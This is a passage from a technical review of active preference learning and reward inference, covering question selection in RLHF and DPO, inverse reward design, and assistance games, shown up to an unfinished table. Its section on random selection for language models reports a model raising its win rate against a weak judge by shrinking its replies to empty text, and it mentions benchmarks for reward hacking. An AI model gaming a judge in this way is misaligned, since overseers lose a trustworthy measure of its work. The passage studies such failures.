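In the simulated robot tasks, programs trained with 700 human answers nearly matched ones trained on the true reward. With 900 answers, which took less than an hour, a simulated one-legged robot learned to do backflips. Nobody had a reward function for backflips, and a person could hardly have demonstrated a backflip with that body. Asking has a clear advantage in such cases because the person only needs to recognize good behavior.

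Christiano and colleagues chose the questions by training three reward models on different random samples of the answers. They drew ten times as many pairs of clips as they needed and kept the pairs on which the three models disagreed most. *Offline Preference-Based Apprenticeship Learning* (2021) scores disagreement as $p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the fraction of models that favor the first clip. The score is highest when the models split evenly. Like volume removal, it doesn't account for whether a person could answer the question reliably.

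When Christiano and colleagues replaced this method with random selection, some tasks went better. They called their method a crude approximation and left the ideal criterion, the value of information, to future work. Other changes clearly made training worse. When they asked all the questions at the start of training, the Pong program sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score any, and played endless rallies. When they showed single frames instead of clips in the robot tasks, they would have needed many more comparisons for the same results. *LEMUR* (2026) similarly reports that picking the most uncertain pairs from a tenfold pool gave a modest gain over random selection, and that how much behavior each question covered mattered more.

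Choosing better comparisons would also have saved little money. Christiano and colleagues estimated that an Atari run cost about $25 in computing and $36 in human labor at the US minimum wage. Halving the number of comparisons would have saved $18.

### Adding demonstrations to the comparisons

Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018), in *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, dropped selection by disagreement because it had not improved on random selection and it slowed down updates to the reward model. They tried to reduce labeling effort by using demonstrations instead. Their program first imitated a human expert, then learned from comparisons between randomly chosen clips. A simulated person answered most of these comparisons using the game score.

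Adding the demonstrations typically halved the human time needed to reach a given level of play. Ibarz and colleagues estimate that a person answering comparisons conveys only a few hundred bits an hour, while a demonstration conveys information much faster. A demonstration also takes the program to parts of a game that it would not find alone. In Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, which require a lot of exploration, comparisons alone achieved nothing. In Q\*bert, the program did better with demonstrations and 1,100 comparisons than with 6,800 comparisons alone.

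Comparisons added a lot to demonstrations as well. About 1,000 comparisons were enough to beat pure imitation in seven of the nine games. In Enduro, a racing game, the expert played relatively poorly and the demonstrations hurt performance, but every program trained with comparisons outperformed a human.

Ibarz and colleagues also tried generating answers without asking a person. They paired clips from the program's first attempts, when it had only imitated the expert, with clips from the demonstrations and assumed that a person would prefer the demonstration. These assumed answers helped in the three games that were hardest to explore but hurt in Breakout, where the human player had missed the best strategy. The method relies on passive inference, so it fails when the observed behavior is poor.

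Real people were sometimes worse teachers than the simulated annotator. They favored clips in which the program seemed to be exploring in a promising direction, and the reward model trained on their choices could leave the program stuck repeating useless behavior.

### When to pay for an answer

The studies above fixed the number of questions in advance. In *Active Reinforcement Learning* (Krueger, Evans and colleagues, 2020), the agent decides how many to ask. It sees the reward of an action only if it incurs a query cost, but unseen rewards still count toward its total. Similarly, doctors in a clinical trial may need an expensive test to find out how well a treatment worked, but the treatment affects the patient whether or not anyone runs the test.

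An answer can be worth much more if the agent reuses it. In the earlier train example, an answer that was right 80% of the time was worth 1 unit for one booking, less than the 2 units lost by asking, so the assistant should not have asked. If the traveller will instead take ten such trips and wants the same kind of train each time, the answer is worth 10 units, and the assistant should ask before the first trip. If it waits until one trip is left, the answer is worth only 1 unit.

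Krueger and colleagues use the same reasoning to show that, when an agent chooses repeatedly among fixed options, it should ask for a while and then stop for good. If asking isn't worthwhile now, it won't be worthwhile one step later, because the agent will know no more than it does now and will have less time left to use an answer.

Deciding when to stop asking is harder, because a single answer rarely changes which option looks best. If the traveller's answers are right only 70% of the time, one answer is worth nothing, even over ten trips, so an agent that considers only the value of the next answer never asks the first question. Yet two answers are worth 0.84 units a trip, or 8.4 over ten trips, and asking for them subtracts at most 4.

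Krueger and colleagues' remedy is for the agent to estimate how many answers in a row it would take for the second-best option to overtake the best. The agent requests an answer only if the total cost of that many answers is less than some multiple of the loss it expects from committing now. In their simulations, this rule came close to the best alternative at each cost but never beat it, though its performance suffered less when the cost changed.

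Some rewards are never worth asking about, because knowing them cannot change the agent's choice. In one of Krueger and colleagues' test environments, every route passes through a long corridor that ends in a fork, so the agent should ask only about the two ends of the fork. *Active Reinforcement Learning with Monte-Carlo Tree Search* (Schulze and Evans, 2018) describes the opposite case, Early Fork, in which the agent should ask about every reward because all of them bear on its first choice.

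Preference training reuses each answer many times. In Christiano and colleagues' experiments, people gave feedback on less than 1% of the program's behavior, and the reward model scored the rest. The researchers also asked for feedback more often early on, halving the rate each time the length of training doubled. But they could not stop asking completely, as the endless Pong rallies show. A program that improves gets into situations that the early questions never covered, so it lacks the fixed options that Krueger and colleagues' argument requires.

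### Random selection holds up for language models

Language models start preference training with far more knowledge than an Atari program. Oh, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Random Is Hard to Beat*, tested whether careful selection still helps them. They used direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a language model on comparisons without a separate reward model. DPO instead derives an implicit reward from the model itself. Apart from a term that cancels in comparisons, the reward of reply $y$ to prompt $x$ is

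$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

Here $\pi$ is the current model, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the model before preference training, and $\beta$, previously the rationality coefficient, now limits how far $\pi$ moves from $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. A reply has a high reward if training has made it more likely.

In each round, the model wrote several replies to each prompt, and a judge compared some pairs of them. One version picked those pairs at random. The other, which Oh and colleagues call active preference learning, first kept the prompts with the most uncertain replies, measured by entropy, and then picked the pairs of replies whose implicit rewards differed most. Both versions were allowed the same number of judgments.

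The experiments covered harmlessness, helpfulness and general instruction-following, with 10,000 examples for each. The four language models had between 1.7 and 7 billion parameters. All the judges were AI systems, from DeBERTa, a small, weak reward model, to OpenAI's GPT-5. Oh and colleagues measured how often the trained model's replies beat those of the model before preference training, and how its accuracy changed on seven standard benchmarks.

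Random selection had a higher average win rate than active selection in 17 of the 27 combinations of task, judge and model, though many of the differences were within the noise. It was ahead in all six combinations judged by a GPT-5 model. With GPT-5 itself as judge, the 7-billion-parameter model won 54.7% of comparisons after random selection and 49.0% after active selection, so active selection left it no better than before. Active selection also made each round take 20 times as long, about 181 seconds instead of 9.

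The win rates need care, because a model can learn to raise its win rate with a weak judge without getting better. In one harmlessness run, a model's replies got shorter until all of them were empty, while its win rate rose above 70%. The evidence that active selection makes training more stable is thin. It seemed to prevent such collapses in the smaller Gemma model. With DeBERTa as judge, Gemma's benchmark accuracy fell by an average of 12.4 points under random selection and only 0.4 under active selection. On the instruction-following task, however, a Llama model lost an average of 9.4 points under active selection and gained 1.1 under random selection. Each average comes from three runs, so one collapsed run can produce a gap of this size.

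Oh and colleagues suggest that a pretrained model already has most of the knowledge it needs, that preference training mainly adjusts its style, and that its own replies are varied and relevant enough for a random sample to teach it well. This is plausible, but they did not test it directly, for example by comparing models with different amounts of prior knowledge. They also tested only one method of active selection, which oddly favors pairs of replies with a large difference in implicit reward. A large difference means that the model is already confident which reply is better, so a person's answer teaches it much only when that confidence is misplaced.

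### Methods that do beat random selection

In *ActiveDPO*, Lin, Verma and colleagues (2025) found the same weakness in an older method that also picks pairs with large reward differences. The method did worse than random selection on Llama-2. They think it works early in training, when the model is often confidently wrong, but fails later, when the model's confident predictions are mostly right.

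Their own method, ActiveDPO, chooses pairs based on how an answer would change the model. For each pair, it computes the gradient of the reward difference, which shows the direction in which training on that pair would push the model's parameters. It favors pairs with large gradients in directions that earlier questions have not covered. In each round, it picked 50 pairs out of 3,000, and a reward model trained on human answers judged them. ActiveDPO produced higher average rewards than random selection across three language models and two tasks, summarizing posts and answering long questions. However, the same reward model also produced the final scores, so part of the gain could come from fitting its quirks.

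Zhao and Jun (2026), in *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning*, choose questions whose answers are still in doubt. Suppose the machine estimates that reply A is better than reply B by $\hat{\Delta}$, give or take $D$. Their method picks the pair with the highest value of

$$D - |\hat{\Delta}|$$

If the estimate is 5 give or take 3, the score is −2. The size of A's advantage is quite uncertain, but A is better anywhere in that range. If the estimate is 0.5 give or take 1, the score is 0.5, so that comparison is the one to request first. Two identical replies score 0 because the estimated difference and its uncertainty are both 0, so this method avoids the flaw in volume removal.

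Zhao and Jun give an example with $d$ separate matters. The person has a clear preference on all but one, where the preference has a small strength $\epsilon$. A method based only on $D$ spreads its questions almost evenly across the matters and needs on the order of $d/\epsilon^2$ answers to get them all right. Zhao and Jun's method needs on the order of $d + 1/\epsilon^2$. With $d = 100$ and $\epsilon = 0.1$, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors, the first method needs 10,000 answers and theirs needs 200.

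Most of the saving depends on wanting every comparison right, including the near-ties. Getting a near-tie wrong does very little harm, since the two replies are almost equally good. Many of those 10,000 answers were therefore not worth requesting, judged by their value of information.

In tests on recorded human judgments of chatbot replies, their method predicted held-out answers more accurately than random selection and four other methods. They kept the language model frozen and trained only a simple scoring layer on top of it. They also used the resulting scores to pick the best of eight replies, which is closer to a real decision. Their method also did better on average in this test, but some confidence intervals included zero. They leave open whether training with a better reward model produces a better language model.

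Another approach changes the candidate replies. *PILAF* (Feng, Kwiatkowski and colleagues, 2025) generates half of the pairs from the current model as usual. For the other half, it takes one reply from a version of the model pushed further in the direction of training and one from a version pulled back toward the starting point. An 8-billion-parameter model trained on these pairs matched the standard method's final reward with about 40% fewer judgments, again from a reward model. According to the paper's analysis, the best pairs have similar rewards but very different gradients, meaning the replies are about equally good for different reasons.

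### What could explain the disagreement

| Study | Pairs it asks about | Who answers | What it measures | Compared with random selection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oh and colleagues | Those the model ranks most confidently, on uncertain prompts | AI judges | Win rate and benchmark accuracy | No consistent gain |
| Lin and colleagues | Those that would change the model most in new directions | A reward model | Average reward | Better |
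| Zhao and Jun | Those whose winner is still in doubt | People, from a recorded dataset | Accuracy of the reward model, and its choice among eight replies | Better |

Noise in the answers does not seem to explain why these studies' results differ. Zhao and Jun found a gain even with human judgments, which are probably the noisiest, though Lin and colleagues expect all methods to perform about equally on very noisy data. The candidate pool does not clearly explain the difference either, because both Oh and colleagues and Lin and colleagues drew fresh replies from the model during training. All three studies compared their methods with random selection from the same candidates.

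The studies differ more in what they measured. Zhao and Jun scored the reward model, while Oh and colleagues scored the language model that came out of training, and a better reward model might not produce a better language model. But Lin and colleagues also trained the language model and still found a gain. The selection method most likely explains the conflicting results, since Lin and colleagues saw selection by large reward differences fail in their own experiments. The result from Oh and colleagues is therefore good evidence against that method but weaker evidence against active selection in general. No study has compared all three methods with the same models, judges and budget.

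Three extra minutes of computing per round is a lot when answers from an AI judge are almost free, but it may be worthwhile when experts have to read long replies.

### A few dozen answers or several thousand

Suppose a self-driving car needs to find its owner's preferred merging speed within some range, and the owner answers "faster or slower than this?" without error. If each question splits the remaining range in half, ten answers narrow it to about 0.1% of its original width. Ten questions about random speeds leave about 17% on average, so choosing questions well makes a large difference. After 1,000 random questions, however, only about 0.2% is left, and the owner would never notice the improvement from choosing better ones.

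Strong expectations have the same effect as earlier answers. If the car's initial estimate already placed the preferred speed to within 1% of the range, even perfect questions could remove only that remaining uncertainty. This fits Lin and colleagues' observation that selection methods perform more alike on larger models.

Disagreement between neural networks can also be less useful for choosing comparisons when the networks have learned from very few. *Benchmarks and Algorithms for Offline Preference-Based Reward Learning* (2023) tested selection by disagreement against random selection on a simulated running robot. With 50 comparisons to start and 10 more per round, disagreement scored 41.6 and random selection 34.2. The advantage was smaller with 25 starting comparisons, probably because the networks had learned too little for their disagreements to be informative. It was also smaller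 with 100, which were probably enough to train a good reward model without careful selection.

Choosing comparisons deliberately also tended to help in other studies that collected few answers. In *Uni-RLHF* (2024), choosing them by disagreement worked better than choosing at random with 100 human answers, but it required several rounds of training. *Few-Shot Preference Learning for Human-in-the-Loop RL* (2022) found that choosing by disagreement helped in some robot tasks, especially opening a drawer, and made no difference in others.

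The robot arm avoided the problem of very small budgets because its designers had already listed the features, so it had only a few weights to learn and could compute its uncertainty from the first question. It also had to learn what one particular person wanted. A language model can learn from its training data that most people like clear and polite replies, but not whether a particular traveller prefers a window or an aisle seat. Even a very capable model starts out unsure about such preferences and can expect only a few answers, so it has good reason to choose its questions carefully.

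## A flight-booking assistant that asks about unseen situations

A handwritten reward function is also evidence of what its designer wants, and like other evidence it can fail to settle the decisive point. Designers usually test a draft and edit it until the machine's behavior looks right. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (Mindermann, Shah and colleagues, 2018) gives an example of how this goes wrong.

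Alice is programming an assistant to buy her flights. She likes low prices, but she would pay $5 to avoid a stopover and $3 to avoid flying overnight. She first tells the assistant to minimize the price, and it picks a $6 flight with a stopover. She adds a penalty of 5 per stop, and the assistant picks the $7 nonstop flight she wanted. She thinks the job is done, but she forgot to add a penalty for overnight flights, and the assistant next buys a cheap overnight flight that she would have paid to avoid.

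The three flights below fit this story:

| Flight | Stops | Overnight | Cost under the reward function Alice wrote | True cost to Alice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $6 | 1 | Yes | 11 | 14 |
| $7 | 0 | Yes | 7 | 10 |
| $8 | 1 | No | 13 | 13 |

Alice's reward function picks the right flight, but so does any version of it with an overnight penalty below 6, because the $7 fare plus the penalty is then still less than 13. This includes versions that give a bonus for flying overnight. The assistant has therefore learned almost nothing about whether she minds overnight flights.

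### The written reward function as evidence

Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017), in *Inverse Reward Design*, proposed that a machine should not take a written reward function literally. It should assume only that the designer wrote it because it led to good behavior in the environment they had in mind. If $r^*$ is the true reward function and $\tilde r$ the written one, then

$$P(\tilde r \mid r^*) \propto \exp\big(\beta\, \mathbb{E}[\,r^*(\xi) \mid \tilde r\,]\big)$$

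where $\xi$ is what the machine does in that environment when it follows $\tilde r$. This is the noisily rational choice model again, with written reward functions as the options. For Alice's assistant, overnight penalties of 0, 3 and 5 all fit her final draft equally well.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested the idea on a simulated robot whose designer had planned only for dirt, grass and a target. The robot then had to cross maps that were 5% lava. A robot that took the reward function literally often drove through the lava. One that inferred the range of plausible reward functions and planned for the worst of them mostly avoided it. This second robot did worse when the designer had defined rewards on the output of a terrain classifier, which sometimes mistook lava for the target.

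Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that a robot that plans for the worst would also avoid an unexpected pot of gold. A cautious flight assistant would likewise avoid overnight flights for a traveller who sleeps well on planes. Hadfield-Menell's group expected that asking the designer follow-up questions would solve this problem, and Mindermann and colleagues built a method that asks such questions.

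### Building a question out of reward functions

The assistant offers Alice a short menu of reward functions, because if she wrote her own again, she would write another one that picks the $7 flight. The functions on the menu can all be bad. Suppose it offers two that ignore stops. One counts only the price and picks the $6 flight. The other adds an overnight penalty of 5 and picks the $8 flight. Alice likes neither flight, but the $8 one is slightly better for her (13 against 14), so she chooses the second function. Both flights have one stop, so her choice means that avoiding a night flight is worth more to her than the $2 difference in price. If she made no mistake, her overnight penalty is between 2 and 6.

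Comparisons between bad options can add a lot of information. If ten reward functions lead to ten different behaviors, picking the best one has ten possible outcomes and conveys at most 3.3 bits. Pairwise questions can reveal the full ranking, which has about 3.6 million possible orders and conveys up to 21.8 bits.

Mindermann and colleagues score a menu by its expected information gain about the true reward function. Their program samples a pool of reward functions and computes in advance the behavior each would produce. It puts a random one on the menu, then repeatedly adds the one that raises the score most. For a menu of five from a pool of 100, this takes about 500 evaluations, compared with 75 million for checking every possible menu.

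They designed a second kind of question, in which Alice sets the weight of one or a few features, perhaps with a slider, while the program fixes the others. The program chooses the free features and the fixed values to make her answer informative, which takes up to a few seconds per question.

### How well the questions worked

The researchers tested both kinds of question in two simulated settings. In one, the machine chose among 100 flights with 20 features each. In the other, it moved around a grid, approaching "hot" objects and avoiding "cold" ones. It asked 20 questions about a single training environment, then planned in 100 new ones. The researchers measured regret, the amount by which its plans fell short of the best possible.

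Small menus beat ordinary inverse reward design after as few as five questions, even when the program filled them at random. Ordinary inverse reward design did better on the first question, because a choice from every possible reward function quickly identifies the best behavior in training. Repeating that question added little. Carefully chosen menus did much better than random ones, especially on later questions, and the quick method of building menus did as well as searching through 10,000 random menus.

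Another test used true reward functions in which features interact, as when a stopover is worse at night. The machine could learn these by asking only about simple weighted sums, as long as it allowed for interactions. When it assumed there were none, it became confident but still planned badly in new environments, so a designer who watched only its uncertainty would have thought it was doing well.

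The simulated people made errors at exactly the rate the program assumed, so we don't know how well real designers would answer. The experiments also lack an important baseline, which is to show Alice the $6 and $8 flights and ask which she prefers. Mindermann and colleagues concede that their method is generally overkill for one-off choices like this. For longer tasks, they expected menus of reward functions to be more efficient than comparisons of behavior, but left that test for later.

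A newer method does ask about behavior. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) starts from the designer's reward function and asks people to compare the behavior it produces with that of a trusted reference policy. It then corrects the function only where the reward was too high. On benchmarks built to provoke reward hacking, this did substantially better than learning a reward function from comparisons alone.

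No menu can show what Alice prefers about a feature that never varies in training. If all of her test flights had left in the morning, every reward function on the menu would have led to a morning flight, so her answers would have revealed nothing about night flights.

### Many reward functions fit the same behavior

Alice's overnight penalty is an example of a general problem called unidentifiability. Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, separate its harmless form from its harmful one. Counting in cents instead of dollars, or adding 10 to the reward of every outcome, never changes what anyone should do. Other differences in reward, like the overnight penalty, don't show in behavior in one environment but change the best choice in another.

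More data from the same environment doesn't remove the harmful kind. Suppose one reward function gives a traveller 5 points for reaching a connecting airport and takes 5 away when they leave it, and another gives nothing for either. Every completed journey through that airport gets the same total from both, so a million completed journeys could not tell them apart. But if a storm ends the journey at the airport, the two disagree by 5 points about how bad that is. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) gives the general form. For any function $\Phi$ of the current state $s$, the reward function

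$$r'(s,a) = r(s,a) + \Phi(s) - \gamma\, \mathbb{E}[\Phi(s')]$$

explains the behavior exactly as well as $r$ does. Here $a$ is the action, $s'$ is the next state and $\gamma$ is the discount on future rewards.

This matters much less when future decisions resemble past ones. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, describe how Google Maps improved the quality of its routes by 16–24% by inferring route preferences from 110 million trips. The service only needed to recommend more routes of the kind people already took. Economists face the same problem as Alice's assistant because, as Rawat and Rust explain, they infer preferences to predict how people would respond to taxes or rules that don't exist yet.

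### Changing the situation

An observer who can change the environment can narrow the possibilities. Alice's overnight penalty is between 2 and 6, so the assistant offers her a nonstop overnight flight and an otherwise identical daytime flight that costs $4 more. She takes the overnight flight, so the penalty is below 4. Each further offer can halve the range again.

Amin and Singh turn this into a general procedure for someone who acts without error. The observer first sets up choices between pairs of outcomes to find the best and the worst. It then offers each remaining outcome against a gamble between those two, and adjusts the odds until the person is indifferent. If that happens at a 70% chance of the best, the outcome is worth 0.7 on a scale from 0 (worst) to 1 (best). One environment can contain many such choices, so measuring eight outcomes to a precision of 1% takes only about 13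 environments. The number of environments grows with the logarithm of the number of outcomes.

In practice nobody can rearrange the world this freely, so Amin and Singh also tested an observer who could only build walls in a 10 × 10 maze. One square was worth 10 points to the simulated agent, five were worth 1, and the rest were worth nothing. Watching the agent in a single maze left an error of more than 5 points at best. After 25 mazes chosen for how many possible rewards they would rule out, the error was 0.27, compared with 0.97 after 25 random mazes. Choosing carefully clearly beat choosing at random here, which it has not done in preference training for language models.

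The observer in these experiments sets the options, as a questioner does, though it asks nothing in words. Letting the person and the machine act together is not enough. *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2017), a follow-up paper, notes that an assistance game played in a single environment leaves the same ambiguity.

### Separating wants from errors

Amin and Singh assume that the person acts optimally. Without an assumption of this kind, no number of environments is enough, as Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) prove in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. They describe a person by a reward function $R$ and a planner $p$, which turns wants into behavior and includes all of the person's mistakes and habits. An observer sees only the resulting behavior, $\pi = p(R)$. If Alice always books the cheapest flight, several pairs fit:

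| What Alice wants | How she chooses |
|---|---|
| Low prices | She picks the best flight by her own standards |
| High prices | She picks the worst flight by her own standards |
| Nothing in particular | She books the cheapest flight out of habit |

All three predict the same booking for any set of flights, so testing them on new flights cannot show which one is correct. In fact, every reward function fits the observed behavior, because it can be paired with a planner that produces that behavior whatever the reward function is.

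Armstrong and Mindermann argue that preferring the simplest explanation doesn't help. Reversing both the wants and the planner adds almost nothing to the length of the description, so the second row is about as simple as the first. The third row is probably simpler than the truth, because a true account of Alice would have to describe all her biases. This claim about the third row is a conjecture, since nobody has a true account to measure.

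Armstrong and Mindermann argue that we all reject the second row because of assumptions we already hold about people, which we didn't learn from observing behavior alone, and a machine needs such assumptions too.

They also give an example in which both explanations are believable. A poker player has a full house that only four tens can beat, and her opponent is betting as if he has them. She calls. She may want to win the money and think, given the odds, that he doesn't have the tens, or she may want to flatter him by losing and think, given his confidence, that he does. The two reward functions are exact opposites. Watching her play when she knows his cards would help identify her goal, but only if she has the same goal in both games and pursues it sensibly.

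The usual assumption, noisy rationality, can also fail badly. Suppose a traveller dislikes night flights but always books the first search result, which is always a night flight because the site sorts by price. If the model assigns a 70% chance of booking a night flight to someone who likes them and a 30% chance to someone who dislikes them, ten bookings multiply the odds that the traveller likes them by about 4,800. A starting probability of 50% would rise above 99.9%. The model treats each booking as separate evidence, although all ten have the same cause. Clicks on social media can mislead in the same way.

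Watching people in tasks where their goal is known can give a better model of their errors. *Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) cites a study that estimated drivers' skill from the fact that nobody wants to hit an obstacle. This method still assumes that people make similar errors when their goal is unknown.

### Whether asking gets around the problem

In principle it does not, because an answer is one more action and Armstrong and Mindermann's proof covers it too. Someone who likes night flights and answers truthfully gives the same answers as someone who hates them and always says the opposite of what they think. Armstrong and Mindermann also point out that people's assessments of their own values change with trivial details such as the order of the questions.

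Answers also depend on what people believe about the options. If a booking summary leaves out the departure time, Alice's approval of an overnight flight doesn't show whether she is willing to fly at night. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (2025) analyzes what a machine can learn from feedback if it has an accurate model of the evaluator's beliefs, though some ambiguity can remain even then.

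Still, a model of how people answer seems easier to justify than a model of how they book flights. A booking depends on the sort order, the traveller's patience, the employer's rules and whatever was sold out. Most of these factors are absent when Alice compares two flights side by side. The assistant can also check her answers by repeating a question with the options in a different order, or by asking whether she would rather pay $50 or $80 for the same seat. The second check assumes that she would rather pay less, and that her mistakes on easy questions help predict her mistakes on hard ones. Both assumptions are much weaker than assuming that every booking reflects what she wants.

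Biechy, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Observation to Intervention*, show that the kind of bias matters. In their model, a user repeatedly picks an option and learns from how well it turns out, while an observer sees only the choices. Suppose an airline is on time 60% of the time, and a traveller misremembers half of the late flights as punctual. The traveller then remembers the airline as on time 80% of the time, and will choose exactly like an unbiased traveller whose airline really is on time 80% of the time. The observer can never tell these two travellers apart from their choices. An assistant with access to the airline's records could, but the observer in this model has no such access.

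Biechy and colleagues then let the observer interfere by making an option fail several times in a row. The observer can tell users apart because an unbiased user gives up on the option, while one with strong confirmation bias, who discounts bad news about a favorite, keeps choosing it. But the test can miss a bias that doesn't depend on what the user believes. For example, someone who always notices failures but overlooks some successes would respond to the forced failures just as an unbiased user does. A real assistant could hardly delay flights on purpose, so the result supports testing people in principle more than it supports any practical method.

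### Asking only what would separate good plans

Even when answers are reliable, an assistant doesn't need to learn everything about a person. *Information Directed Reward Learning for Reinforcement Learning* (Lindner, Turchetta and colleagues, 2021) describes a robot that collects food but can move only four steps. The robot doesn't know how much its owner likes each of the four kinds of food. Only two plans could be best. Both collect the cherry and neither reaches the pear, so the robot needs to ask only about the apple and the corn.

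Their method draws several reward functions from the robot's current belief and finds the best plan for each. From these plans it takes the two, $\pi_1$ and $\pi_2$, whose difference in total reward is most uncertain. It then picks the question $q$ whose answer $y$ is expected to say most about that difference:

$$q^* = \arg\max_q\; I\big(\hat G(\pi_1) - \hat G(\pi_2);\,(q, y)\big)$$

Here $I$ is expected information gain and $\hat G(\pi)$ is the robot's belief about the total reward of plan $\pi$. Suppose the robot's belief about each food's reward has variance 1, and the plans differ only in that one collects an apple and the other an ear of corn. The difference between the plans' total rewards then has variance 2. An exact answer about the apple reduces that variance to 1, while an answer about the cherry leaves it at 2. The two questions would have equal ordinary information gain.

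This approximates the value of information without requiring a new plan for every possible answer. Unlike the value of information, the method can still select a question about how much better one plan is when the better plan is already known. Drawing the plans from the current belief makes such questions less common, since it rarely produces a clearly inferior plan.

The benefit was largest where much of the environment didn't matter. In one test, simulated robots had to move along a corridor and stop at a goal, and a simulated expert rated clips of their movement. After 20 ratings, a swimming robot trained with this method had a regret of 2.4, compared with 11.8 for random questions and 13.3 for ordinary information gain. For a four-legged robot, the figures were 2.2, 15 and 17.2. The other methods spread their questions along the whole corridor, while this method's questions started near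 the robot and moved further along as the robot improved.

In a simpler driving task, the advantage over ordinary information gain was small. In eight standard robot tasks with neural networks and 1,400 comparisons, the new method learned faster on average, but random selection beat it in a few. It also takes far more computing time, about 40 hours in the corridor tasks compared with two or three for the other methods. That may be worthwhile if experts who can answer the questions are scarce. All the answers in these experiments came from simulations.

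The saving comes from ignoring whatever doesn't matter in the current environment, which is how Alice's assistant went wrong. Once she has settled on the $7 flight, every reward function that is still plausible leads to the same purchase. With Lindner and colleagues' method, the assistant would have nothing left to ask, while with Mindermann and colleagues' it would go on to ask about night flights. Lindner and colleagues acknowledge that their method may not suit a reward function meant for new environments, and they suggest choosing questions for a range of environments instead. Alice's assistant would then judge each question by the flights she is likely to need later, so it would be worth asking about night flights but not about a feature that almost no flight has.

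## Assistants that help with a building task by watching

Alice's flight assistant learned a reward function and then used it to buy flights. People who help a friend build a shed rarely separate learning from helping. They pass planks, watch where the friend puts them, and ask about the door once the walls are up. An assistance game models a machine that learns while it helps. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) describes it as a game for two players on the same team.

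The person and the assistant act in a shared environment. At step $t$ the environment is in state $s_t$, the person takes action $a^H_t$, the assistant takes action $a^R_t$, and both receive the same reward $R(s_t, a^H_t, a^R_t; \theta)$. Here $\theta$ stands for what the person wants, such as the plan of the shed. The person knows $\theta$, while the assistant starts with only a prior over it. Together they try to maximize the expected total

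$$J = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=1}^{T} \gamma^{t-1} R(s_t, a^H_t, a^R_t; \theta)\Big]$$

where $\gamma$ is the discount on later rewards.

Each player's best action depends on what the other will do. Designers usually simplify this by fixing a model of the person, $\pi_H(a^H \mid s, \theta)$, which gives the probability that someone who wants $\theta$ takes a given action in state $s$. The assistant can then treat the person as a part of the environment that reacts in a predictable way. Shah, Freire and colleagues showed in *Benefits of Assistance over Reward Learning* (2020) that fixing this model turns the game into a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), the standard model of planning when something important is hidden. Here $\theta$ is hidden, and the assistant updates its belief about $\theta$ by Bayes' rule each time the person acts, whether by answering a question or nailing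 down a plank.

A plan for this game specifies what the assistant does after every possible sequence of events. Asking, waiting and helping are all actions in the plan, and the assistant compares them by the total reward they lead to. It needs no separate score for questions, because the total already includes the better decisions an answer makes possible and the time the question takes. The total also includes the effects of later questions, so it captures the value of answers that are useful only in combination. If questions annoy the person, the designer has to include the annoyance in the reward.

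### Leaving a question until it matters

Shah and colleagues argue that this gives an assistant an advantage over a machine that learns the reward function in one stage and acts on it in the next. The assistant can postpone a question until the answer matters and skip it if it never does. In one of their examples, a robot fetches an apple for a person. If the apple turns out to be wormy, the robot has to put it in the trash or the compost, and it doesn't know which the person prefers.

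Suppose that 20% of apples are wormy, the penalty is 5 for using the wrong bin and 1 for asking a question, and the robot assigns each bin an equal probability of being right.

| When the robot asks about the bin | Expected loss |
|---|---|
| Never | 0.5 |
| Before it starts | 1.0 |
| Only if the apple is wormy | 0.2 |

A robot that has to ask all its questions beforehand should not ask this one, and it will use the wrong bin for 10% of apples. A robot that can ask later asks about only one apple in five and never uses the wrong bin. Similarly, Alice's assistant could have waited to ask about night flights until one was the cheapest option, as long as it still treated her preference as uncertain.

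Postponing a question works only if the person will be available later. If the person is about to leave and 60% of apples are wormy, the robot loses 1.5 on average by never asking, so it should ask before they go. If the person is already away, the robot can do work that will be useful whatever their answer is. Shah and colleagues describe a robot that makes pie dough while it waits to ask about the filling.

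Assistance games face two serious objections. The first is that solving them is intractable in general, because a POMDP planner has to consider every belief it might come to hold, and earlier studies of these games mostly had around ten possible goals. The second is that a wrong model of the person can make the assistant confident of the wrong goal, as with the traveller who always booked the first search result.

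### Acting so as to teach

*An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018) points out that ordinary inference from behavior assumes the robot only watches and the person acts like an expert working alone, ignoring the robot's need to learn. Assistance games drop both assumptions. According to *Pragmatic-Pedagogic Value Alignment* (2017), a person in such a game has a reason to act informatively, because a better-informed robot is more helpful. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that behavior that is best for a person working alone can be worse for the team. In the cooking tasks in *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update*, the simulated person chose steps that helped the robot recognize the recipe, so the robot learned faster.

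*Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (Lazarski and Fisac, 2026) shows how much this can matter with only four blocks. Two blocks are already stacked. The person wants either a wide shape, which needs two more blocks at the side, or a tall shape, which needs one at the side and one on top. The person places the third block and the robot places the fourth.

Suppose the robot initially puts the probability of the wide shape at 25%, and it assumes that the person builds as if alone. Someone who wants the wide shape has to place a block at the side. Someone who wants the tall one can start with either block, so they start at the side half the time. After seeing a block at the side, the robot's confidence in the wide shape is

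$$\frac{0.25}{0.25 + 0.75 \times 0.5} = 0.4$$

The robot therefore puts its block on top and completes the tall shape. If the person had started on top, the wide shape would also have been impossible, so a person who wants the wide shape can't get it from this robot, whatever they do. The same happens whenever the robot's initial confidence in the wide shape is below one third.

Lazarski and Fisac's solution is to have the robot assume that the person is trying to teach it. Someone who wants the tall shape can start with a block on top, which rules out the wide shape and takes no extra work, because the blocks can be placed in any order. A robot that expects this will take a first block at the side to mean the wide shape. The robot can therefore learn from the first block which shape the person wants, without asking.

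The robot's assumption has to match what people do. With the same 25% prior, the pair completes the right shape this often:

| | Person builds as if alone | Person teaches |
|---|---|---|
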